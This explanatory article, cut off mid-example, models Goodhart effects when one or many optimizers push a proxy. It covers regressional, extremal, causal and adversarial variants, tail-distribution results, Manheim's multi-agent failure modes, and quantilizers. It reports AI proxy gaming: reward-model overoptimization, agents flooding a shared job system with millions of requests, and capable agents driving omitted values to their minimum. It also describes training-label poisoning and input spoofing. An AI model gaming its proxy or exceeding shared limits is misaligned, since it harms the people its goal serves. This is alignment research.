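# Models of Goodhart Effects Among Many Interacting Optimizers

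## Goals, proxies and the question of many optimizers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people or machines optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, and adds that the law remained popular wisdom, with no mathematical definition, until a few recent attempts to give it one.

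The simplest formal models of Goodhart effects have one optimizer and one measure, but hospitals, firms and AI systems seldom optimize alone. Each optimizes its own measure, and its actions change the results the others get. Researchers use models with many interacting optimizers to study what happens in these cases, and in particular whether many weak optimizers can damage a goal as much as a single strong one.

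### An ambulance target

English ambulance services are a well-documented example. The government set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. Officials expected this to save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. From 2002 the target counted towards published star ratings for ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service. A trust with no stars faced public shaming, and its chief executive could lose their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

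Part of that rise came from altered records. Around a third of trusts had "corrected" response times by hand, and some trusts' records had a suspicious spike at exactly 8 minutes. Trusts also differed fivefold in the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, which made the percentages hard to compare. But ambulances did get faster. The health inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance against the target had risen by up to 20% since 1999.

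A goal is what the people who set up a system want from it, and they usually cannot measure it in full. Here the goal was saving lives. A proxy, or metric, is the measurable quantity that is optimized in place of the goal, which for the trusts was the share of calls reached in 8 minutes. Optimization pressure is how hard somebody pushes a proxy, and in this case the star ratings created it. Distortion is the shortfall in the goal that comes from optimizing a proxy, or only part of the goal. Here it would be the extra lives that the same effort could have saved if it had gone into saving lives instead of improving response times. A Goodhart failure occurs when optimizing the proxy stops serving the goal or harms it. It is unclear whether the 8-minute target caused such a failure, since Bevan and Hamblin had good data on response times but little on how many patients survived.

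### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects by mechanism into four variants, and writers on AI still use the scheme in 2026. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants to steer a system. Each possible state *s* of the system has a true value *G*(*s*), the goal, and a measured value *M*(*s*), the metric. The regulator cannot see *G*, so it picks a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. Raising *c* applies more pressure.

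Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant and the only unavoidable one. The metric equals the goal plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

A state with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also has a lucky draw of noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution. If both average zero, the expected goal at a given metric score *m* is

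*m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise))

When the goal and the noise have equal variances, a state that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and a state that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. Half of the selection pressure is wasted on noise, but in this model more pressure still raises the expected goal value. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, the goal and the metric can move in opposite directions among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

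Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure moves the system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models the relation changes at a boundary *a*:

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*

If *a* = 10, *x* = 0 and *y* = −8, a regulator who pushes the metric from 5 to 10 raises the goal by the same amount, but pushing the metric from 10 to 11 drops the goal from 10 to 3. The regulator could not have predicted this drop from data below 10, so this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the program will give higher scores to ever longer answers, even past the length at which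 more words stop helping.

Causal Goodhart requires intervention, whereas the two variants above need only selection. The regulator acts on a variable and breaks the link that made the metric informative, which can happen in three ways. If a common cause drives both the metric and the goal, fixing that cause at its maximum leaves only unrelated noise in each. If the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable, setting that variable changes the metric but may not change the goal. The regulator can also set the metric directly, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything. All three can happen even when the regulator starts with correct information. For example, a planner with an accurate map of wind speeds can make it wrong by building so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind.

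Adversarial Goodhart brings in a second party with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it takes a little unpacking. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant factor *X*:

*M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*

An agent who knows this selects first, on a metric of the agent's own, the product of the agent's goal and *X*:

*M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> × *X*

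Suppose *G*<sub>A</sub> and *X* can each be +2 or −2. The agent keeps the states where their product is high, which are those where both are +2 or both are −2. This step alone gains the agent nothing, because half of the remaining states are bad for it. The regulator then selects for high *M*<sub>R</sub>, which favours *X* = +2. This removes the states where both are −2 and leaves only those that are good for the agent.

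A better-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive that adds the metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator had not considered. The altered ambulance times fit this pattern. Adversarial Goodhart is the only variant that requires two optimizers, and Manheim later extended the scheme to failures among several parties.

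### The same pressure, divided

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a common finding from the literature on single optimizers: the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, and it depends on the proxy rather than the optimizer's intent. If so, it would not matter whether the pressure comes from one optimizer or a thousand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy's specification is astronomically long, whereas a sufficiently limited agent can use the same proxy and improve on the status quo. This could be a reason to split a big job among many limited agents, but the theorem covers only one agent, so it does not establish whether many would stay harmless when they act together.

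Suppose one strong optimizer applies a total pressure *P* and causes a distortion *D*<sub>1</sub>, while *N* weak optimizers apply *P*/*N* each and together cause a distortion *D*<sub>N</sub>. The question is whether *D*<sub>N</sub> is smaller than, equal to or larger than *D*<sub>1</sub>, and how the answer changes as *N* grows. Answering this requires first making three choices.

One choice is the unit of pressure. Consider a searcher who looks through 1,000 options and takes the one with the best score. Counting options, a hundred searchers with 10 options each apply the same total. Gao and colleagues use another unit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the outcome from an ordinary random draw. For the best of *n* options it is

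log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives about 5.9 for a search over 1,000 options and 1.4 for a search over 10. The divergences of independent searchers add up, so the hundred small searches total about 140, some 24 times the pressure of the big one, and four of them would roughly match it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses a third unit, the share of options that survive selection. Three successive selections on the same proxy, each keeping the top tenth, leave the top thousandth. Depending on the unit, then, a hundred, four or three weak optimizers can exert "the same total pressure" as the strong one. Gao and colleagues also warn against using the divergence to compare different methods of optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains a model step by step on its scores, produced far more divergence than picking the best of *n* for a similar effect. The same difficulty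 arises in comparing a strong optimizer of one type with weak optimizers of another.

A modeller must also choose whose goal counts. That party is called the principal, and an agent is a party that acts for a principal. The choice is simple with one principal but harder when several parties' interests conflict. English hospitals, for example, had a target of seeing emergency patients within 4 hours, and Bevan and Hamblin recount that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be confident of meeting it. The hospitals' figures showed no problem, but the patients waited just as long, and the ambulances could not answer other calls while parked outside. Many models deal with such conflicts by computing welfare, the total or average payoff of the parties the modeller includes, so the size of the distortion depends on which parties those are.

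The last choice is the coupling, the dependence of one agent's results on what the others do. Without coupling, *N* optimizers are just *N* separate copies of the single-optimizer problem, and their distortions add up. The ambulance queue is a case of coupling, and it can take quite different forms:

- selection among searchers, where many agents search separately and somebody keeps only the result with the best score;
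- shared limits, where each agent stays within a bound that their combined effect breaks;
- shared resources, such as a fishery or a market, where each agent's use leaves less for the rest;
- delegation, where several principals each send an agent whose instructions are slightly wrong;
- competition for rank, where an agent gains only by scoring higher than others;
- networks, where one agent's output is the next agent's input.

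### Games and simulated agents

Researchers study coupled optimizers mainly with games and agent-based models. A game consists of a set of players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the outcome may be one that no player intended.

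The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. In the version in Brilliant's online lesson *Game Theory*, two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or to defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year. If both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the goal is to minimize the total years in jail. A single optimizer choosing for both prisoners would have them cooperate, for a total of two years. Two optimizers who each minimize their own sentence, which is only part of that goal, end up with a total of four. The distortion of two years comes entirely from the coupling between their choices, since neither makes a mistake or misreads a metric. Whether the result is a failure depends on the goal,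 since a prosecutor who wants long sentences would consider it a success.

Games this small have exact solutions. When there are many agents, or when agents differ from one another, follow rules of thumb or learn as they go, the equations are often too hard to solve, so researchers use agent-based models. These are computer simulations in which many agents follow simple rules and the researcher observes the overall outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) dates the method to models of segregation and cooperation from the 1970s and 1980s. A simulation also shows the whole history of a process, whereas an equilibrium analysis may not show whether the agents would ever reach the equilibrium.

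A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, and a mathematician can often see from the formula how the result changes with a parameter, but the assumptions may describe no real agent. A simulation establishes less, as Axtell (2000) explains in *Why Agents?*. If a model A produces a result R, the run proves "R if A" but doesn't show how much A could change before R disappears. The only remedy is to run the model many times with different parameters and starting conditions, and when there are many parameters, nobody can try every combination. Axtell also warns of artifacts, which are results caused by an accident of programming, such as the order in which the agents take their turns.

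Simulations are good at producing counterexamples. If a hundred weak optimizers lower the goal further than one strong optimizer in a single run, and the result is not an artifact, that run refutes the claim that dividing optimization pressure always helps. Estimating how often this would happen among real firms or AI systems is much harder, because small changes in the rules can have large effects later. For that reason, *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* describes agent-based models as often better suited to exploring which mechanisms could produce a pattern than to predicting real-world behaviour.

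## One strong search compared with many weak searches

When a single optimizer optimizes a proxy harder, the effect on the goal depends more on how often the proxy's errors are very large than on how accurate the proxy is on average.

### Errors among the top scores

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the noise model of regressional Goodhart, *M* = *G* + error, and most of its results assume that the error is independent of the goal. The effect of stricter selection on the goal depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values more than five standard deviations above the mean are thousands of times rarer than values more than three above it. A power law has a heavy tail, in which each doubling of a value makes it rarer only by a constant factor, such as eight.

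With normal goals and normal errors, the Goodhart effect is weak. The correlation between score and goal among the top options goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this case benign and extends it to goals and errors that are correlated with each other. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has a smaller variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold *m* is about

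*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, that is two thirds of *m*. A covariance of 0.5 lowers it to 0.625 of *m*, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it to 0.75 of *m*.

Heavy-tailed errors are worse. When goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, the expected goal value of the selected option first rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply to that of a random pick. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach a high score, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to options with low goal values. When goal values also follow a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide, but if the error does, score and goal become negatively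 correlated among the top-scoring options.

The amount of pressure this takes varies enormously. For the bounded goal, a rough rule in the same paper is to keep at least a share √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the options, where *ρ* is the overall correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, an optimizer can discard only about half the options, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But in the paper's example with two power laws, the harmful effect appears only when the optimizer keeps no more than about one option in four million.

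*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains how the tails of the goal and error distributions affect the likely makeup of a very high score. With normal distributions, an extreme value of either part is so improbable that a very high score most likely combines a moderate amount of goal with a moderate amount of error. With tails heavier than an exponential distribution's, it most likely combines an extreme value of one part with an ordinary value of the other, and the extreme part is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

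If the error is independent of the goal, this can lower the expected goal no further than its starting average. One reader of the essay objected to the word "catastrophic" for that reason. Real harm requires errors that depend on the goal. *On Goodhart's law* constructs a case where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected goal falls without limit. It also simulates a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal correlated at 0.8. The candidate with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539.

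Smaller errors do not always help either. In an example from the discussion of the essay, the goal is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4, so the expected goal rises without limit as the threshold goes up. If the error is removed from every option whose goal lies outside the range −1 to 1, nearly all very high scores come from mediocre options inside it, and the expected goal can't rise above 1.

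It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They add that heavy tails are pervasive in many real-world applications, so future sources of reward may well have them.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also measure everything it covers perfectly and still omit something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a principal who values *L* attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy covers only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less for the others. They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could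 raise the proxy further by moving resources from that attribute to a covered one.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The principal's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero, true utility is initially 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5, where true utility is at its maximum of 20. A weaker agent that stopped there would have achieved the best possible result. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, so a stronger agent continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The proxy and true utility are then both 14.1, which leaves true utility lower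 than at the start.

The loss is modest here because the attributes have a floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for unlimited loss, which requires the feasible states at or above each level of utility to form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually lowers utility. If the omitted attributes can also fall far enough, full optimization takes the principal's utility below any given level. As a remedy, they study letting the principal revise the proxy at regular intervals, which produces gains in their model.

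A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model rules out improving one thing without making another worse. The objection is fair, and it matters for comparing weak and strong optimizers because a weak one may still be finding improvements without trade-offs, while a strong one has probably used them up.

### When limited capability helps

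*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, has a theorem on the benefits of limited capability, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The setting has a finite number of policies and outcomes. The baseline is a random choice among the policies that would look best to somebody who knew nothing specific about the environment or the principal's wishes. The agent chooses its policy, or a random mix of policies, to maximize

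*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline)

Here *λ* is the optimization pressure. When *λ* is near zero, the agent stays close to the baseline, and as *λ* grows, the agent puts more weight on the policies with the highest proxy reward. By the theorem, however little information the designer can give about the goal, some proxy within that limit and some value of *λ* will beat the baseline on average. This requires only that some baseline policies have a chance of being better than others, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

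The theorem shows only that such a combination exists. It does not show that a proxy already in use has a safe level of pressure, and it gives no way to find that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The penalty is also infinite for any policy outside the baseline set, so the agent can only reweight policies within that set. The companion result, that a highly capable agent brings about catastrophe, depends on the strong assumption that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a similar one. An extension lets outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups must still be independent.

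### One search over 1,000 options or 100 searches over 10

Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. For the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximate expected value

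(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

The expected maximum of standard normal draws is 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 1.54 for 10. Multiplying by 1.41, the standard deviation of the score, gives the expected top score. The goal and the error each contribute half of it because their variances are equal. Distortion in this example is the difference between the goal value an agent gets and the goal value it would have got by choosing from the same options using the goal itself.

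| Expected value | One search over 1,000 options | Each of 100 searches over 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen option | 4.58 | 2.18 |
| Part that is goal | 2.29 | 1.09 |
| Part that is error | 2.29 | 1.09 |
| Goal value when searching on the goal itself | 3.24 | 1.54 |
| Distortion | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Dividing the search does not make the proxy more accurate. Error makes up half the score in both columns, and both kinds of searcher lose 29% of the goal value they could have had. The strong searcher is further out in the tail, so it has more goal value and more error.

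Comparing one pick with a hundred is a little unfair, though. A principal who can use 100 options could have a single searcher keep the top 100 of all 1,000, for an average goal value of about 1.24. The average for the hundred separate searchers is lower, at 1.09, because each must submit something even when its ten options are all poor.

Now suppose that a funder keeps only the highest-scoring of the 100 picks. The highest-scoring of all 1,000 options also has the highest score in its own group of ten, so that group's agent submits it and the funder keeps it. This is the same option that the strong searcher would have chosen, with the same goal value and the same error. This holds in every run and for any distribution of goals and errors. None of the agents has to be powerful, and nobody has to intend the result. The same thing happens in a market when all buyers choose the product with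 the best rating, and it may happen again with each new generation of products.

With this last step, 1,000 agents searching 10 options each are equivalent to one search over 10,000, and the distortion in the winning option rises from 0.95 to about 1.13. Without it or any other coupling, extra agents only produce more picks of the same quality, and the distortion stays at 0.45 per pick. The combined effect of small harms then exceeds their sum only if together they cross some threshold.

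The equivalence holds only if the funder uses the agents' own scores. If the funder instead measures each pick again, with independent errors of the same size, the winner's expected goal value rises from 2.29 to roughly 2.4, because an option that won its group through a lucky error is unlikely to be as lucky the second time.

### Rare but very large errors

Heavy tails can reverse the ranking of weak and strong searchers. As a crude example, suppose the metric is perfect for most options, but one in 500 has a fault that gives it an enormous score unrelated to its goal value. A search over 10 options has a 2% chance of including a faulty one, so its expected goal value is 1.51, close to the 1.54 it would be without faults. A search over 1,000 options has an 86% chance, and its expected goal value is only 0.44. Among a hundred weak searchers, about two submit a faulty option and the rest do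 well. But if a funder then keeps only the top-scoring submission, it is faulty 86% of the time, the same rate as for the single strong search.

Something similar can happen even with normal distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) covers the case in which a language model writes *n* answers to a problem and a scorer picks one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, a larger *n* first helps and then hurts. With means *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *μ*<sub>w</sub> for correct and wrong answers, and standard deviations *σ*<sub>c</sub> and *σ*<sub>w</sub>, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

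*n* = exp( (*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(*σ*<sub>w</sub> − *σ*<sub>c</sub>)²) )

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula gives about 259, which is between the 10 answers in the weak search and the 1,000 in the strong one. If half of all answers are correct, the best of 10 is correct about 71% of the time, and the best of 1,000 only about 57%. The formula is an approximation and does not give the exact peak in accuracy, which comes well before 259 in this example.

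Picking the best of *n* is also a fairly gentle way to optimize. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall off at least as fast as exp(−*x*<sup>*θ*</sup>). For large *n*, the reward from the best of *n* then grows at most in proportion to (log *n*)<sup>1/*θ*</sup>. Going from 10 options to 1,000 raises that limit by a factor of 1.7 when *θ* = 2, as for a normal distribution, and by a factor of 9 when the tail is heavier, with *θ* = 1/2. The paper concludes that best-of-*n* avoids the severe failures that reinforcement learning can suffer under such rewards even when it includes a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence. A strong optimizer trained by reinforcement learning could therefore do worse, relative to many weak searchers, than these examples suggest.

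### Errors that agents share

So far each agent has had its own ten options. If all 100 agents instead score the same ten options with the same metric, they all choose the same one. In the normal example, the expected goal value is still 1.09, but the standard deviation of the average goal value across the 100 picks rises from about 0.08 to 0.82. With the faulty metric, there is a 2% chance that all 100 picks are worthless and a 98% chance that none are, whereas separate options gave about two worthless picks out of 100. Agents that use the same incomplete proxy also all neglect the same attributes, so their mistakes cannot cancel out.

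The effect of searching also depends on whether the metric's error differs between options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a metric that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly. More searching, by one agent or many, therefore doesn't cause such an error to produce a worse choice.

Separate errors can be an advantage when agents compete for the same options. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model firms that all want the best applicants but estimate each applicant's true value with some error. The firms either share a single estimate, as if they had bought the same screening software, or each make their own. An applicant gets a job if at least one estimate is above the hiring cutoff, so with separate estimates only the applicant's highest one matters. When there are many firms and errors have light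 tails, each applicant's largest upward error is about the same size. The firms therefore hire almost exclusively the best applicants, even if each firm's own estimates are poor.

When firms share an estimate of each applicant, an applicant whom the estimate underrates is underrated by every firm. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings, the firms that shared an estimate hired many weak applicants and missed many strong ones. However, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get their first choice, and applicants as a group were better off. Whether the shared error counts as a distortion therefore depends on whether the firms or the applicants are the principal.

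This advantage of separate errors disappears when the errors have long tails. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that as the number of evaluators grows, every candidate's chance of selection approaches the same constant, regardless of true value. One large overestimate is enough to get any candidate in, and each additional evaluator adds another chance of one. Exponential errors fall between the two cases. In a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, adding colleges made little difference when errors were exponential. With long-tailed errors, a single shared evaluation would select better than many independent ones, because it gives each candidate only one chance of being greatly overestimated.

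## A classification of failures between several optimizers

The searchers in these examples choose among fixed options. Agents that act on a shared system can also change it, so one agent's actions may break the link between another agent's metric and its goal. Manheim sorted such cases into five failure modes: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimization, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option.

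Manheim first listed the five failure modes in a 2018 forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. The post had no formal models. Manheim meant the list to be complete and free of overlaps, but was not sure it was either. A 2019 paper kept the five modes and added at least one toy model of each. In these models, each agent *i* has a goal *G*<sub>i</sub> and a metric *M*<sub>i</sub>, and optimizes the metric without coordinating with the others or knowing in advance what they will do.

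According to the paper, all five modes occur because every agent relies on a simplified model of its surroundings, and other agents are especially hard to model. Its main example is poker, where a player's best bet depends on the other players' cards, what they will infer from the bet, and what their own bets are meant to make the player believe. The number of possibilities grows so fast with each extra player that nobody can work through them all.

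### Accidental steering

Accidental steering occurs when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, and the change causes one of the four single-optimizer failures. It is the most directly relevant of the five modes to comparing weak and strong optimizers, because it requires no hostile agent and no agent could cause the failure alone.

Manheim's Model 1.1, called group overoptimization, builds on extremal Goodhart. Raising the metric serves the agents' goals up to a boundary *a* and harms those goals beyond it. Each agent can move the metric by less than *a*, but their combined effect is larger than *a*. Suppose *a* is 10 and five agents can each add 3. Three agents raise the metric only to 9, but all five raise it to 15. If the goal gains one point for every unit up to 10 and loses one for every unit after that, it ends at 5 instead of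 10.

A single agent able to add 15 would do the same damage, but a safety test of that agent would reveal the problem, which separate tests of the five weak agents would miss. Manheim also expects uncoordinated agents to spread out over a system, because a factor nobody else is manipulating is usually easier and more rewarding to manipulate. They may then push the system into a state that none of them has seen before.

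Model 1.2, the catastrophic threshold, adds a limit that the agents cannot see. Each agent controls only its own variable *x*<sub>i</sub>, which is also its metric. All agents share one goal, which depends on the sum *S* of their variables:

*M*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub>

*G*<sub>i</sub> = *a* + *S* when *S* ≤ *T*, and *G*<sub>i</sub> = *a* − *S* when *S* > *T*

Here *a* is just a constant, and *T* is the hidden limit. With *T* = 100, the model gives these results:

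| Number of agents | Metric of each agent | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | 95 | *a* + 95 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 100 | *a* + 100 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 105 | *a* − 105 |
| 53 | 1.9 | 100.7 | *a* − 100.7 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | *a* − 105 |

When fifty agents go from 1.9 to 2.1, each agent's metric improves slightly, while the goal falls by 200. No agent can detect this fall from its own metric. Adding three agents at 1.9 has much the same effect, even though the original fifty change nothing. One agent cannot undo the damage alone. If one of the fifty agents at 2.1 stopped completely, the total would still be 102.9, and three would have to stop to bring it below 100.

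Distortion in this model is the shortfall from the best possible value, *a* + 100. It is 205 both for fifty agents at 2.1 and for one agent at 105. The model assumes that only the total matters, so many weak optimizers do as much harm as one strong optimizer with the same total. But the strong agent can see the total, which is its metric, and could stop at 100 if it learned the value of *T*. To stop at the same total, the weak agents would also need to know how many of them there are and what the others are doing.

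Manheim's example is fishing in several regions. Each group sees only its local fish, but when the combined catch passes a threshold, the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly. In the toy model, agents who could observe the shared goal would soon correct themselves, because once they were over the limit, any agent that cut back would improve the shared outcome. In a fishery, the agents may notice the collapse only after it is too late to correct, because the fish recover so slowly.

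Manheim acknowledges that the example also differs from the model because fishing groups are typically selfish. A commenter on Manheim's follow-up post, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, objected that overfishing would happen even if everybody knew exactly what it would cause. Manheim's general objection to game theory is that it assumes rational agents who know one another's objectives, which real agents never fully do. Both points hold, but for different cases. Agents with a shared goal fail because they don't know about a limit, so information would help them, whereas fishers who each keep their own catch may go on overfishing even with perfect information.

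### Coordination failure

A coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals may be compatible. In Manheim's main model of it, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Anything an agent spends on bidding is no longer available for using the resource.

Suppose two agents bid for a resource, and each has 100 units to spend. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 99 units left to put it to use. If both bid 40, each still gets half but has only 60 units left. The higher bids waste 78 units in total. Manheim gives the agents a stake in each other's results, so neither wants this outcome, and in one variant their reward functions are identical. The waste occurs because they do not anticipate the contest. His example is research funding, where the effort scientists put into winning grants can sometimes outweigh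 what the grants add.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case among AI agents. The agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The model is less clearly about Goodhart's law than the threshold model is. Its equations contain a goal but no separate metric, so a reader has to treat the share of the resource as the proxy. The same commenter considered this mode a kind of large prisoner's dilemma and thought accidental steering was the only new mode of the five.

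### Three ways to exploit another optimizer

The remaining modes involve a victim and an opponent. In adversarial optimization, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how the opponent can influence the system. The victim wants a high value of *x* but sees only a score with noise that varies in size with a second variable, *y*. The opponent wants *x* to be low and can see both the score and *y*. It selects cases where the score is low and *y* is large, so that the victim gets mostly noise when it later picks the highest score.

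Noise alone can cause much of the harm. Suppose the victim picks the best of ten options and *x* is normal with variance 1. With a noise variance of 1, the expected winning score is 2.18 and the expected *x* is 1.09, as in the earlier search example. If the opponent leaves only options with a noise variance of 9, the expected winning score rises to about 4.9 and the expected *x* falls to about 0.49, so the victim's metric improves while its results get worse. Manheim gives an example from finance in which sophisticated traders make trades that trick others into buying or selling, then profit from the price change.

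This mode also includes the earlier model in which an agent selects on the product of its own goal and an irrelevant factor. The 2018 post placed that model under goal co-option. Manheim calls the opponent's metric in that model purely parasitic because it is useless to the opponent until the victim makes its own selection.

In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent corrupts the evidence the victim learns from, either by adding false evidence (spoofing) or by hiding true evidence (filtering). Suppose a product has ten honest reviews at each level from one star to five, for an average of 3. Adding ten false five-star reviews raises the average to 3.33. Discouraging the ten one-star reviewers from posting raises it to 3.5 without any false reviews. In markets, a trader who places orders and quickly cancels them is spoofing, whereas the trades in the previous mode are real.

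Goal co-option requires the most access. The opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses it to change the victim's reward function, intercept its output or alter its data. Manheim gives the example of an attack on a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The attack flips a limited number of labels in the training data, which severely reduces the classifier's accuracy.

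The commenter saw spoofing and co-option as special cases of adversarial optimization, and adversarial optimization as a special case of the principal–agent problem, in which a party delegates work to an agent with its own interests. Manheim agreed that much earlier work existed. The overlap matters little when comparing weak and strong optimizers, because the harm in all three modes depends less on total optimization pressure than on how unequal the agents are. Manheim expects agents with accurate models of their opponents to manipulate simpler agents, and faster systems to exploit slower ones. If many weak optimizers replaced one strong one, each could therefore be easier for a strong outsider to exploit than the original was.

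### Limits on how hard each agent optimizes

If strongly optimizing a proxy is dangerous, one remedy is to build agents that optimize less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two such designs. A satisficer takes the first action that scores above a threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from a top share of actions, such as the best tenth. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers and gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash.

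A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of its usual actions makes each action at most ten times as likely as before. This limits the risk from rare, disastrous actions. It is also consistent with the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a single agent under limited optimization pressure can benefit from an imperfect proxy.

Manheim accepts that such limits can keep an agent from exploiting others or from overoptimizing by accident, but he argues that they don't protect it from exploitative agents or from systemic failures caused by interaction. We can check the claim about systemic failures with the threshold model. Suppose each agent can choose any *x*<sub>i</sub> from 0 to 3, all equally likely at first, and the threshold *T* is still 100. Forty agents that maximize their metrics reach a total of 120 and cross the threshold. Forty quantilizers that each pick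 from the top half average 2.25, for a total of about 90, and almost never cross it. Fifty of the same quantilizers reach about 112.5 and almost always cross it.

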